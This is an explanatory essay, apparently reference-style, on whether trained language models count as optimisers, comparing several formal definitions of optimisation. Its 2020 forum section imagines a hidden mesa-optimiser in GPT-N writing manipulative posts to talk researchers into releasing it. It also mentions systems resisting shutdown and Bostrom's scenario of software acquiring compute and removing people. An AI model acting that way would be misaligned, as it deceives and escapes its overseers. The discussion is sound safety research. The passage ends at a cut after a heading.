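# Whether trained language models are optimisers

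## What is being asked about GPT-N?

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and gives a probability for each thing that might come next. Developers start with a network of arbitrary numbers and use a second program to adjust them little by little so that the predictions improve. This adjustment is optimisation in the mathematical sense, a search for numbers that make an error small. Researchers disagree about whether the finished model is also an optimiser. Some see it as only a fixed function from text to probabilities. Others think a program that predicts human writing well enough may have to contain something that searches for ways to reach a goal.

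### How a model learns and how it writes

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text that each have a number. In the simplest programs, a token is a single character. Andrej Karpathy's teaching program MicroGPT, which the blog post *MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs* explains, gives each distinct character an integer. Large models mostly use longer chunks, often a whole word or a piece of one. A model's context is the text it receives as input, including any it has already generated. Wollowski (2024), in the lecture slides *Transformers*, uses the context "Thanks for all the" and asks how probable "fish" is as the next word. The model computes a probability for "fish" and, in the same run, for every other token in its vocabulary.

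This work is done by a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths, called weights, determine what the network computes. The network's adjustable numbers are also called parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into the Olmo 3 family of models, gives the family's two sizes as 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the context to the full set of probabilities.

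To improve the weights, developers need a measure of how bad the predictions are. They take text that people have already written, so that the right next token is known, and measure how much the model's probabilities leave it surprised. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) writes this number, the loss, for a text of n tokens as

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\theta}(t_i \mid t_1 t_2 \dots t_{i-1})$$

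where θ stands for the weights and tᵢ for the token in place i. If the model gave "fish" a probability of one half and "fish" is what comes next, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. If the model gave it one chance in a hundred, the token adds about 4.6. Dividing the sum by n gives the average surprise per token. Even a perfect predictor would keep some loss, because the words so far do not settle the next one.

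The trainer is the algorithm that changes the weights. Its basic rule, as *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives it, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \nabla \text{loss}(\theta)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The trainer moves every weight a small step downhill, of size η. This is gradient descent, and most developers now use a refined version called Adam. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024) explains that in practice the computer runs a forward pass on a batch of items, averages the errors and only then adjusts the weights, since adjusting after each item makes them fluctuate. It then repeats the process with the next batch, and this cycle is called the training loop. The model has learned nothing at the start, and a sample that *AI and humanity's long conversation*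 prints after 200 steps still looks essentially random.

Writing text is a different procedure from training. Software runs a forward pass, picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. It computes no loss, and the weights stay as they were. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* lists training a GPT-type model and prompting one as two separate algorithms, and Karpathy's file likewise has one loop for training and another for writing. The two procedures also differ in where the context comes from. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) stresses that during training on text, the context always comes from the data and never from the model's own output. In this kind of training the model chooses no words, so it never has to continue from its own choices, and it only assigns probabilities to words that somebody else has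 already written.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues texts, which is not quite the same as answering questions. The essay *Janus' Simulators* discusses a model that gave a poor answer to a question, then a smarter one when the user changed the prompt. According to the essay, the model was never trying to answer. It was first completing a text about the question, and then one in which a smart AI answers it.

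The assistants that most people use have had further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says that developers usually train the base model again on selected examples, and also reward it for desirable outputs and penalise it for undesirable ones. Olmo 3's developers made two models from the same base, one that follows instructions and a "thinking" model that writes out its reasoning. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), divides the later training of each into fine-tuning on examples, tuning on preferences and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own text and the trainer adjusts the weights according to how well that text scored. So "the model" can mean a network trained only to predict other people's words or one whose weights have also been adjusted in response to its own, and an argument about the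 first need not hold for the second.

### The question of July 2020

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is the type of network that nearly all these models use. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and its text could be very hard to tell from a person's. Transformers also improve fairly steadily as developers add weights, data and computing power, so it was easy to imagine GPT-4, GPT-5 and so on. People began to write "GPT-N" for any such model, present or future.

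In July 2020 a user of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, asked what could concretely go wrong if somebody had GPT-N write a post for the forum. GPT-N was a hypothetical language model that could write blog posts at least as well as a team of human experts. The prompt would be the first sentence of a series on the best ways to audit the thinking of complex machine-learning models. GPT-N could then do the researchers' work for them, unless the post was manipulative. The user wanted to know whether there was a specific reason to expect manipulation in a particular direction, or only a general unease about something nobody understands.

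One person answered by giving the prompt to a language model and posting its first output. The output opened with a promise of an objective comparison of approaches, followed by three definitions of "artificial intelligence". The poster cut it off before it reached auditing.

A more worried respondent supposed that GPT-N, while computing its predictions, might also be running a superintelligent learned optimiser (a "mesa-optimiser", in the forum's term) that understands its situation and behaves like an agent. It could write only what readers would find plausible, but a clever writer can make a compelling case for either side of many questions. The optimiser could choose the case that served its ends, until it had convinced enough people that some step was safe when that step would in fact release it. The respondent did not think this very likely for the next few models, and possibly not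 for any, because the training focuses so narrowly on the next token. Asked what such an optimiser would want, the respondent had no answer and thought it mattered little. The respondent's more general reason for worry was that language is so hard that a program which masters it has probably come to do something agent-like inside.

The respondent conceded that this argument would apply to almost any fairly weak learning method on a fairly hard task, and added that it was very unclear how much weight to give it. An argument this general is a reason to look inside a network, but it can't be used to predict what will be found there.

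Another commenter thought the fear was misplaced, arguing that GPT-N does not distinguish itself from its surroundings and has no concept of affecting them, so nothing in it could scheme. The commenter did expect it to perfect the art of pleasing a crowd and write very persuasive prose. Someone replied that even this assumed too much, since GPT-3 was trained to lower prediction loss, without regard to how readers responded.

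In a third contribution, a commenter considered an inner optimiser with a seemingly harmless objective, to predict the next token correctly, which is exactly what the trainer selects for. Such an optimiser might try to acquire more computing resources to improve its predictions, and it would have to do all of this within a single forward pass. The commenter was unsure whether gradient descent could find such a system.

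The people in this exchange disagreed about what happens inside a network, but none of them had evidence from inside one. They were all reasoning from how such models are trained and from the text the models produce.

### Four things that go by the name "optimiser"

Part of the trouble is that people in this debate apply the word to different things.

| Candidate | What it consists of | What changes while it runs |
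|---|---|---|
| The trainer | The algorithm that adjusts the weights | The weights, in the direction that lowers the loss |
| The trained model | The network with its weights fixed | The context, as new tokens join it |
| The training system | Model, trainer and data taken together | The weights, and with them the model's predictions |
| The deployed model in a loop | Model, software, tools and surroundings | The context, and whatever the tools can reach |

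Programmers who say "optimizer" nearly always mean the algorithm that trains the model. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning, for example, lists the "AdamW optimizer" as a standard part of the training loop. Nobody disputes that this algorithm is an optimiser, and the 2020 question arose from a dispute about whether the trained model is one too. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the algorithm that does the training the "base optimizer" and what it finds the "learned algorithm", which may or may not be an optimiser itself. Everyday usage blurs this distinction because, as *AI and humanity's long conversation* points out, "neural network" can mean either the adjustable thing that goes through training or one particular version with its numbers fixed.

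*The ground of optimization* treats the optimiser and the thing being optimised as one physical system, and looks at how the whole behaves instead of looking for a separate optimiser. By that standard, a network that only detects faces in images is an AI system but not an optimising system. The network together with its trainer and data is a different system, which may count as an optimising one.

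Few people use a deployed model as a bare network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Developers can also put a model in an agent loop, which is software that runs the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it picks and feeds the results back as text. The model and loop together may pursue a goal a user has just typed in, whether or not the network performs any optimisation within a single forward pass.

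Nothing computes a loss when the trained model is in use, so the model has no loss to minimise. Someone who says that GPT-N is an optimiser because it minimises its loss is therefore describing the trainer, or perhaps the training system.

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far better than a loose cap or no cap would. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski, argues that this doesn't make the cap an optimiser, because it is a rigid object and the optimising happened earlier, when somebody who wanted the water to stay in designed it. Hubinger and colleagues use the example to distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. Likewise, a low loss shows that GPT-N's training worked, but does not show that the model searches for anything.

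A bottle cap is obviously too simple to contain a search procedure, but a network with billions of weights may not be. Hubinger and colleagues note that a network could run a planning algorithm, predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. The essay *Optimisation* draws a related contrast between behaviour that selection has shaped to achieve an outcome, as when bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics, and behaviour guided by predictions about the outcome. It adds that everything of the predictive kind originally arose from selection. Human beings are the obvious example. So knowing that a model came from a selection process doesn't tell us whether it is an optimiser.

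### Why the answer matters

Many predictions of dangerous AI assume a system that steers towards an outcome. Such a system looks for another route when it meets an obstacle, and an attempt to switch it off is an obstacle. This reason to expect resistance doesn't apply to a system that only maps text to probabilities.

Filan worried that programmers might build a steering system without knowing it. They might train a controller to earn high reward, and it might come to choose its actions by an internal measure that closely tracks the reward during training. After deployment, the measure and the reward can diverge. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which every door seen in training is red. A system that learned to reach doors and one that learned to reach red things score equally well there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second system will navigate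 skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. A program that had simply broken down would worry people less, because it could not navigate skilfully to any goal.

The hopeful inference also depends on what GPT-N is. *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents GPT-3 as a strong sign that "paperclip maximiser" disasters are not especially hard to avoid. In these scenarios, a powerful system pursues a goal without a good model of human psychology, intent or ethics. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing plausibly has some understanding of all three. Whether it also pursues goals is a separate question, and knowing what people want does not by itself make a system act on it.

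Even if GPT-N is not an optimiser, it may not be safe. The respondent who feared an inner optimiser in 2020 also described a danger that doesn't require one. Predicting the next token is a different target from producing good arguments. If researchers choose their next projects partly based on what the model writes, small errors could feed back and lead a whole field astray. The respondent thought this less plausible because they trusted the field to keep track of the truth. The remedy would be to check arguments better, rather than to inspect the network for a hidden optimiser.

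Six years later, the basic question still had no agreed answer. In 2026 a reader of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site, posted *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, asking whether there was an accepted threshold between the two or whether the distinction depends on the observer. A commenter on Filan's post had earlier defended the second view, arguing that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphise things, and that bubbles in boiling water would seem alive to us if we did not know how they worked. Someone replied that certain search algorithms still look like optimisation even when we understand them completely, down to the physics.

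The respondent told the 2026 reader that pinning this down is an open research question. Roughly, the respondent said, something is more of an optimiser the more reliably it reaches the same target from different starting points and despite different obstacles. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, always tries to win at Go. A base model does radically different things when its prompt changes, so it is less of an optimiser, though clearly intelligent. The reader wondered whether it was all a matter of degree. The respondent's example covered only base models "in their raw form", which leaves open how a model would do on the same test after reward training, or inside an agent loop with a goal written into its prompt.

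## What makes something an optimiser?

The respondent who compared AlphaGo with a base model offered only a rough definition of an optimiser, and other researchers have proposed more precise ones. Some definitions classify a system by the result it achieves and others by the procedure it runs, so they can give different answers even for a thermostat. Two test cases recur in this literature, Filan's bottle cap and a human liver, each of which helps bring about a result it does not seem to be aiming at.

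### Hitting a small target

The earliest of these definitions measures results. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, starts from a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a measure of how many outcomes there are. He then asks what share of them are at least as good as the one that actually came about. If S is the set of outcomes and s* the actual one, the optimisation power in bits is

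$$\log_2 \frac{|S|}{|\{s \in S : s \succeq s^*\}|}$$

where ⪰ means "ranks at least as high as". Suppose there are a million possible outcomes and a process brings about the single best one. Its power is log₂ of 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. If it reaches only the hundredth best, the fraction is 10,000 and the power drops to about 13.3 bits. Each further bit means a target half the size.

The score depends heavily on what one assumes would happen without optimisation. Yudkowsky remarks that a person would need far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Almost any fluent paragraph, including one by GPT-N, scores very high against that random baseline but might score close to zero against ordinary human prose. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, makes the baseline explicit as a default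 distribution, which represents either what one would expect if nobody acted or the result of some standard action.

The number also doesn't measure how the process reached its result. Commenters complained that it doesn't count the attempts the process needed, and that a method that climbs the only hill in a landscape can score the same as one that finds the highest peak among many. Yudkowsky accepted that effort is a separate matter. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had to write the program only once, but the machine has to work out every game afresh. One commenter went further, arguing that since a program can now play provably perfect checkers, the game would seem to need no more optimisation power than water needs to run downhill. Another replied that something may still have had to optimise to produce that solution.

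Yudkowsky meant the measure partly as a way to detect optimisers, since a very improbable good outcome is evidence that something optimised for it. But a commenter pointed out that if every optimiser we might meet would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

If a high score were enough to make something an optimiser, the bottle cap would be an extremely powerful one. As a toy calculation, suppose that without the cap each water molecule would be equally likely to be inside or outside the bottle. Keeping all of them inside then scores one bit per molecule, and half a litre of water has more than 10²⁵ molecules.

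Yudkowsky can avoid this problem because he adds a condition for treating something as an optimiser. Assuming that it has a goal must improve our predictions of its behaviour, and no simpler description can predict it equally well. If a coin always comes up heads, we can say just that, and adding that it wants to come up heads gains us nothing. Likewise, "water cannot pass through it" covers everything the cap does. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that the condition concerns the observer's knowledge as much as the system. He thinks a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human brain as we predict the parts of a machine, without mentioning goals. By this standard, whether a network is an optimiser could change with our understanding of it, even if the network stayed the same.

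Filan set out to refute a slightly different definition in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Under that definition, a system optimises for a goal if and only if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or had been scrambled at random. The cap meets this definition easily. So does the liver of a person who is trying to make money, because without a working liver the person would presumably earn nothing. Filan denies that this makes the liver an optimiser of its owner's income. He is happy to call it an optimiser of something else, since it does its jobs in the body reliably and helps keep the body's condition steady.

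Filan later noticed that the definition also excludes optimisers that make no difference to the outcome. In a Frankfurt case, a thought experiment about moral responsibility, a person chooses to do something that, unknown to them, they would have ended up doing anyway. Many people still hold the person responsible. Similarly, suppose a robot tidies a room while a second robot waits to take over if the first one stops. The room would be just as tidy without the first robot, but the first robot is still the one tidying it. Making a difference to an outcome is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for optimising.

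### Searching for it inside

If results are a poor guide to whether a system is an optimiser, one can look at its internal workings instead. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. They insist that whether a system is an optimiser depends on which algorithm it physically runs. Its inputs and outputs cannot settle the question, even if its behaviour happens to maximise something.

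The bottle cap does not qualify as an optimiser, because it runs no algorithm. A liver presumably doesn't either, since it regulates the blood without comparing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues also exclude most networks that classify images. Their example of a network that does qualify is TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built in a search through a tree of predicted future states.

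By requiring internal structure, Hubinger and colleagues avoid a problem with any purely behavioural test. According to *Defining optimization*, one could declare that whatever a system ends up doing was its target. Hubinger and colleagues grant that even a brick has a "behavioural objective" of this kind, which awards 1 for doing what the brick does and 0 for anything else. They regard such an objective as useless because it predicts nothing that we did not already know. They care about the objective that the system actively uses to choose between candidates.

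However, the definition may exclude humans, whom Hubinger and colleagues use as their main natural example of a learned optimiser. In their analogy, evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes. Plants only carry out heuristics that worked, while human brains run goal-directed optimisation algorithms with their own objectives. Critics reply that presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective for the rest to maximise. If they are right, humans don't meet the definition, and the analogy loses its best example.

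Evolution also fits the 2019 definition awkwardly, since no genome contains a statement of what counts as fit. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* uses that definition and argues that people should be much more careful about using evolution as an analogy for AI development.

The word "explicitly" causes much of this trouble. Consider a single line of Python that a critic offered:

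`y *= 1.5 - x * y * y / 2`

The line contains no stated objective. Yet if x is 4 and y starts at 0.4, running it repeatedly takes y to 0.472, then 0.498, then very nearly 0.5, which is one divided by the square root of 4. The critic suggested a looser rule, under which something counts as an optimiser if somebody can work out its objective fairly directly from its parts, without simulating the whole run. This rule would include the line of code and might include the brain. It would also replace a sharp boundary with one that depends on how hard the objective is to find.

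Another objection is that search may be the wrong property to worry about. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. In one counterexample, a small network playing a simple game with chests and keys learns to head for the nearest key. It does no explicit search, yet it behaves just as a key-maximiser would. A critic concluded that researchers should study networks whose skills carry over to new situations while their aims do not, whether or not those networks search internally. A researcher who summarised this argument for a newsletter agreed, and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would meet the 2019 definition. Showing that GPT-N contains no search would therefore answer the question as Hubinger and colleagues pose it, but would not rule out all the behaviour that led them to ask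 it.

### Solving a problem or steering the surroundings

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, thinks that people conflate two meanings of “optimizer”. In *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), he uses “optimizer₁” for a system that solves an optimisation problem as a computation, such as a linear-programming solver, which might find the most profitable mix of products for a factory with limited materials. An optimizer₂ is a system that acts so as to push its surroundings in a particular direction, as a human does.

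A system can run an optimisation algorithm without steering the world towards particular outcomes, and the reverse is also possible. A linear-programming solver runs such an algorithm, but if its output were connected to a robot's controls, there would be no reason to expect the robot to go anywhere in particular. A simple reinforcement-learning agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation and adjusts the entries as rewards come in. It comes to steer its small world quite systematically, yet Skalse says it runs no internal optimisation algorithm. One could object that picking the largest entry in a row is a tiny search, and neither Skalse nor the 2019 definition specifies how small a search can be and still count.

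The distinction matters for arguments about danger. Skalse quotes a passage from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which software that is only supposed to find a solution finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and removing people who might interrupt. Skalse considers this an unexplained jump from the first kind of optimiser to the second. A program may run a very powerful optimisation algorithm without choosing its output for its effect on the world.

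One commenter rejected the distinction altogether, arguing that a solver runs on a physical computer and rearranges physical matter, so every optimizer₁ is an optimizer₂ with a narrow field of action. Skalse had foreseen this objection and answered it by comparing two computers. One solves large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. They plainly differ in something other than power, because the first may be the better solver. Every computer affects its surroundings, if only by giving off heat, but an optimizer₂ must systematically bring about some state of its surroundings.

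Other comments described ways a solver could become something that steers the world. A solver will not normally make this change itself, but a training procedure can make it from outside. Another route is to give a powerful solver a full description of how the world behaves and have it find actions that would achieve some goal. Its answer is a plan. The commenter who raised this case was inclined to count the system only as a solver if nobody carries out the plan, and as both kinds if the solver acts on it.

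Abram Demski had made a similar distinction a few months earlier in *Selection vs Control* (2019), and he later said he thought the two were the same, though his own was broader. A selection process can try any candidate, get a score for it and try another, and only the final choice matters. Many computer algorithms work like this. A control process follows a single path through the world. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and adjusts its course as it flies. It cannot go back, and each decision changes which decisions are open to it later.

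This also affects how one measures optimisation power. In a selection process, the alternatives are explicit, so one can compare the winner with a random candidate, much as Yudkowsky proposed. For a missile, the alternatives are flights that never happened, so the analyst has to imagine them. The missile may also have no representation of a goal, in which case the analyst has to specify the goal too.

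Demski wrote the post in reply to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition covers selection and deliberately leaves out control. The definition excludes bottle caps, as they intended, but also much more capable things. Demski arranges examples in a series, starting with a bottle cap, which has almost no sensors or moving parts. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat and achieves a great deal in a difficult environment, though no part of it seems to represent a target. A guided missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, but probably calculates its course by formula. Only the chess program at the end of the series clearly searches, and it is also a controller because it cannot take back its moves. Demski thinks that systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. A liver, which senses and corrects the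 state of the blood, would come near the thermostat in this series.

Demski could not find a clean boundary between selection and control. Perfect feedback does not define selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Nor can control be defined as early choices affecting later ones. Demski counts a gambler playing several slot machines with fixed odds as a case of control, even though no pull affects later ones, because each pull wins or loses real money. He came closest with the idea that only the end result counts in selection, whereas each step counts in control. Evolution is a counterexample, because it is clearly selection but never produces a final result. He ended by suggesting that the distinction may sort kinds of analysis better than kinds of object, and said he was probably still somewhat confused.

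### Systems that find their way back

Alex Flint's definition, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), applies to a whole physical system. An optimising system tends to move into a small set of configurations, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must still tend towards the same target set when something disturbs it on the way.

His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It holds a current estimate x and tries to lower

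$$y = (x^2 - 2)^2$$

which is zero when x is √2. The slope of this curve is 4x(x² − 2). At a starting estimate of 1 the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 the program moves to 1.004, then to about 1.008, and so on until the slope is almost flat. Now suppose somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer, but this one starts correcting the change at the next step and still arrives at √2.

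Flint counts every number the computer can store as a possible starting point, which is too many. Starting at −1 leads to −√2 rather than √2, and at exactly zero the slope is flat, so the program stops at once. If it starts at about 22.4 or above, each step overshoots by more than the last. This isn't a serious problem for his account, because he holds that every basin has an edge.

Another of his examples is people building a house. If a visitor knocks down some walls at night, the builders rebuild them the next day. Billiard balls in motion fail the test because nudging one makes them come to rest somewhere else. A satellite also fails because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

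Flint describes optimising systems along three dimensions:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can cope if somebody moves it to another spot on the road, but not if somebody corrupts a critical part of its computer's memory.
- **Duality** is how far one can separate the part that optimises from the part that it optimises. A robot moving a vase separates neatly. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from lost branches, but no part of it does the optimising to the rest.
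- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target and leave it just as capable. A few altered memory cells can send the robot's vase to another place. No such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

Robustness comes in degrees, so on this account optimisation does too. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom unless something blocks it. A system that also includes a robot tasked with getting the ball there can overcome barriers too.

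The bottle cap is not an optimising system in Flint's sense. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If somebody moves a molecule outside, nothing tends to bring it back. A person earning money, together with the economy around them, is an optimising system, because the person will get round many obstacles. The liver is a necessary part of that system, but Flint thinks there may be no answer to whether it is "the optimiser", just as there is none to whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. He would ask only about the whole system.

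Filan takes almost the opposite position. In a later review of *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, he wrote that the post expresses his view of agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. On that view, one can hope to learn whether a network is an optimiser by examining its internals. For Flint, one must first specify which system is in question, and a model may belong to an optimising system without being the optimiser in it. Flint does accept that in a highly dual system, such as the robot and its vase, people can identify the part that does the optimising.

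### Where Flint's definition strains

The most direct counterexample is a program that optimises in one step. Given a bowl-shaped function such as x² − 6x, it works out a formula for the slope, 2x − 6, finds where the slope is zero, and returns 3. This is surely optimisation in the mathematical sense, but the program has no estimate that gradually improves, and nothing in it corrects a disturbed value. If somebody changes the 6 in the slope formula to an 8 halfway through, the program returns 4 instead of 3.

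Flint found the case fascinating but noted that such methods are rare in practice, and that most solvers work by repeated improvement. Another commenter proposed treating the program's initial state as the starting point, since any run is a path through the computer's possible states. The critic replied that those initial states need not include the target states, so the system does not move from a large set into a smaller part of it. The objection matters because Flint opens his essay by asking how optimisation in a computer relates to optimisation in the physical world, and his definition, which covers algorithms that improve an answer step by step, seems to miss those that calculate it directly.

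The definition can exclude too much for another reason. A highly capable AI might want only to keep a chess set in a certain position, and stop caring once anybody disturbs the pieces. Its target set and its basin would be the same, so it would not count as an optimiser, for the same reason that the bottle cap does not. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because at any speed they would rather go faster. Several commenters proposed replacing the target set with a scale of better and worse outcomes.

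Other examples suggest that the definition is too broad. A metal bar with one hot end reaches an even temperature from almost any starting state, and does so again after somebody reheats one end. A programmer can also enlarge the basin by adding variables that the program always resets to zero. In these cases, whether something counts as an optimiser depends heavily on which configurations the observer chooses to count and which end states they see as a natural group.

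One critical reviewer of Flint's essay accepts that the definition is useful but finds little new in it, because physicists and mathematicians already study such systems as attractors. The reviewer's main complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. On the reviewer's account, an agent can steer any of a whole class of possible worlds to a result without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas a ball in a valley reaches its result only in one particular world. The reviewer argues that if researchers leave out learning and discuss only the risks of optimisation, they will have to group AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, even though these problems need quite different remedies. The reviewer also notes that Flint places optimising systems midway between AI systems in general and goal-directed agents, but illustrates the middle group with a tree and never with an AI.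 These are good reasons to doubt that the term "optimising system" identifies what is dangerous about AI, but weaker reasons to deny that a ball in a valley optimises.

### The definitions applied to four machines

Four simple machines show how far the definitions diverge: the square-root program, a thermostat, the one-step solver and a feed-forward face recogniser. "Feed-forward" means the image passes through the network's layers once, from input to answer. A language model's forward pass has the same form, so the last column is the closest to GPT-N making a single prediction. This similarity proves little under the search definition, because a network with many layers might carry out the steps of a search in successive layers.

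The verdicts on the face recogniser under Flint's definition and the search definition are the authors' own. Most of the other verdicts apply the definitions to cases that their authors did not discuss, and a few are debatable. Flint's square-root program computes the value of its objective at every step but never uses it. The program moves by the slope alone, so deleting the line that states the objective would not change the answer. Whether it "explicitly represents" an objective therefore depends on whether the formula for the slope is enough. The one-step solver is hard to place in Demski's scheme. It tries no candidates, so it does not look like selection. Demski says that a search that lacks the resources to test any option, and has only the objective's formula, turns into pure control, but the solver has no surroundings to control.

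| Definition | Square-root program | Thermostat | One-step solver | Face recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power (Yudkowsky) | High: it hits a tiny range of the numbers a computer can store | About 4.9 bits for holding a one-degree band out of 30 equally likely ones | High, since the method makes no difference | One bit per photo if it gets every yes-or-no answer right, against random guessing |
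| Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes, if the slope formula represents the objective | No: it compares no alternatives | Doubtful: it has the objective but tries no candidates | Not in general |
| Two senses (Skalse) | Solves a problem | Steers its surroundings | Solves a problem | Neither |
| Selection or control (Demski) | Selection | Control | Unclear | Neither, it seems |
| Optimising system (Flint) | Yes | Yes, together with the heater and the room | No, if the critic is right | No |

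## When do the model, the trainer and the data together count as an optimiser?

Flint's square-root program repeatedly adjusts one number in memory to lower the value of a function. A training run does much the same with billions of numbers, so Flint's definition would probably count it as an optimising system too. *The ground of optimization* discusses a similar system, a computer that runs gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function. Flint describes this system physically, taking its configurations to be arrangements of the computer's atoms. The basin contains every arrangement in which a working computer is running the program, and the target set contains those in which the memory holds the right answer. He counts the whole machine to avoid studying "some inert part of the system" that something else is optimising, and a file of weights on a disk is inert in this sense.

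### A training run with one weight

Suppose a text consists only of the letters A and B in random order, and 75% of them are A. A model with a single weight w gives A the probability

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

and gives B the rest. Its loss, the average surprise per letter, is

$$L(w) = -0.75 \ln s(w) - 0.25 \ln\big(1 - s(w)\big)$$

and the slope of this curve is s(w) − 0.75. The slope is zero when the model gives A a probability of 0.75, which happens at w = ln 3, or about 1.099. The loss there is 0.562. No weight does better, because the letters come in random order.

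The weight w starts at 0, where the slope is −0.25. With a step size of 1, the trainer moves w to 0.25, then to 0.438, and eventually to about 1.099. Suppose someone then overwrites the settled weight with −1. The table compares a model whose trainer is still running with an identical model whose weight is frozen.

| Steps after the change | Weight in training | Its loss | Frozen weight | Its loss |
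|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | 1.063 | −1.000 | 1.063 |
| 1 | −0.519 | 0.856 | −1.000 | 1.063 |
| 5 | 0.519 | 0.597 | −1.000 | 1.063 |
| 10 | 0.914 | 0.566 | −1.000 | 1.063 |
| 20 | 1.077 | 0.562 | −1.000 | 1.063 |

The training run passes Flint's test because it returns to the same target after the disturbance. The frozen model fails because it keeps giving A a probability of 0.269 in a text that is mostly A, however long anyone runs it. An observer can calculate its loss, which is 1.063, but that number has no effect on the model.

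The basin in this example is very wide, since in principle every starting weight leads to 1.099. A run that starts at 100 needs about 400 steps, because the slope above the target is never more than 0.25. On a computer, numerical precision limits the basin. At a weight of 10¹⁷, the usual number format is too coarse to register a change of 0.25, so the weight stays where it is.

The target set is better defined by a level of loss than by a single weight. Trainers work through the text in batches, so each slope is only an estimate. If each batch here were one letter, a weight at 1.099 would jump to 1.349 after an A and to 0.349 after a B, and it would never settle. Smaller steps reduce the jitter but don't end it. A target set defined by a loss below 0.57, for instance, includes all weights between about 0.82 and 1.39.

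If 75% of the letters are B instead, the slope becomes s(w) − 0.25 and the same trainer moves the weight to −1.099. The data therefore help determine the system's target. Somebody could get the same effect without changing the text by editing one line of the program so that it reads every A as a B and vice versa. In Flint's terms, the system is highly retargetable.

### Many weights and many low points

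Flint's computer had a bowl-shaped function with one lowest point. Real networks don't have such a function, and adding a second weight to our model shows why. If we replace w with the product of two weights, a and b, the model gives A the probability s(ab), and every pair whose product is 1.099 is equally good, including 1.048 and 1.048, and −1.048 and −1.048. If someone changes both weights in the first pair to slightly negative values, training can move them to the second pair and leave them there, so that the loss returns to its earlier value but the weights do not.

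Training gets stuck if both weights start at exactly zero. The slope for a is b times (s(ab) − 0.75), and the slope for b is a times the same quantity, so both slopes are zero and the trainer makes no change, although the loss is 0.693. This starting point lies outside the basin, which is one reason developers start with random numbers instead of zeros.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, disturbed real networks in a similar way. They trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly altered the weights of one copy and then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, so that the alteration was the only difference. They then measured the loss along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the loss rises in the middle, the copies have ended in separate regions of low loss. (In the two-weight example, the line between the two pairs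 passes through zero, where the loss is 0.131 higher than at either end.) Early in training, changing a single weight reliably sent the copies to different regions, even though both were trained long enough to perform about equally well. The effect weakened quickly when the change came later in training, and networks that had already been fully trained were far more stable, but more training sometimes made language models less stable again.

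An early nudge changes the final weights, but the networks still reach low loss. A critic could treat the change in weights as evidence against calling a training run an optimising system, since a nudge also changes where the billiard balls come to rest, and they fail Flint's test. But Flint allows a target set to have many members, such as all the shapes that his tree could have at full size. On this reading, the target of a training run is low loss rather than any particular model.

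Gao (2021) notes in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* that developers often stop training very large models while the loss is still falling, because continuing until it levels off is not the most efficient use of computing power. Flint suggests judging a system only up to some fixed time. With that amendment, the model, trainer and data can together count as an optimiser even if the loss is still falling when developers end the run.

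### Disturbances that happen by accident

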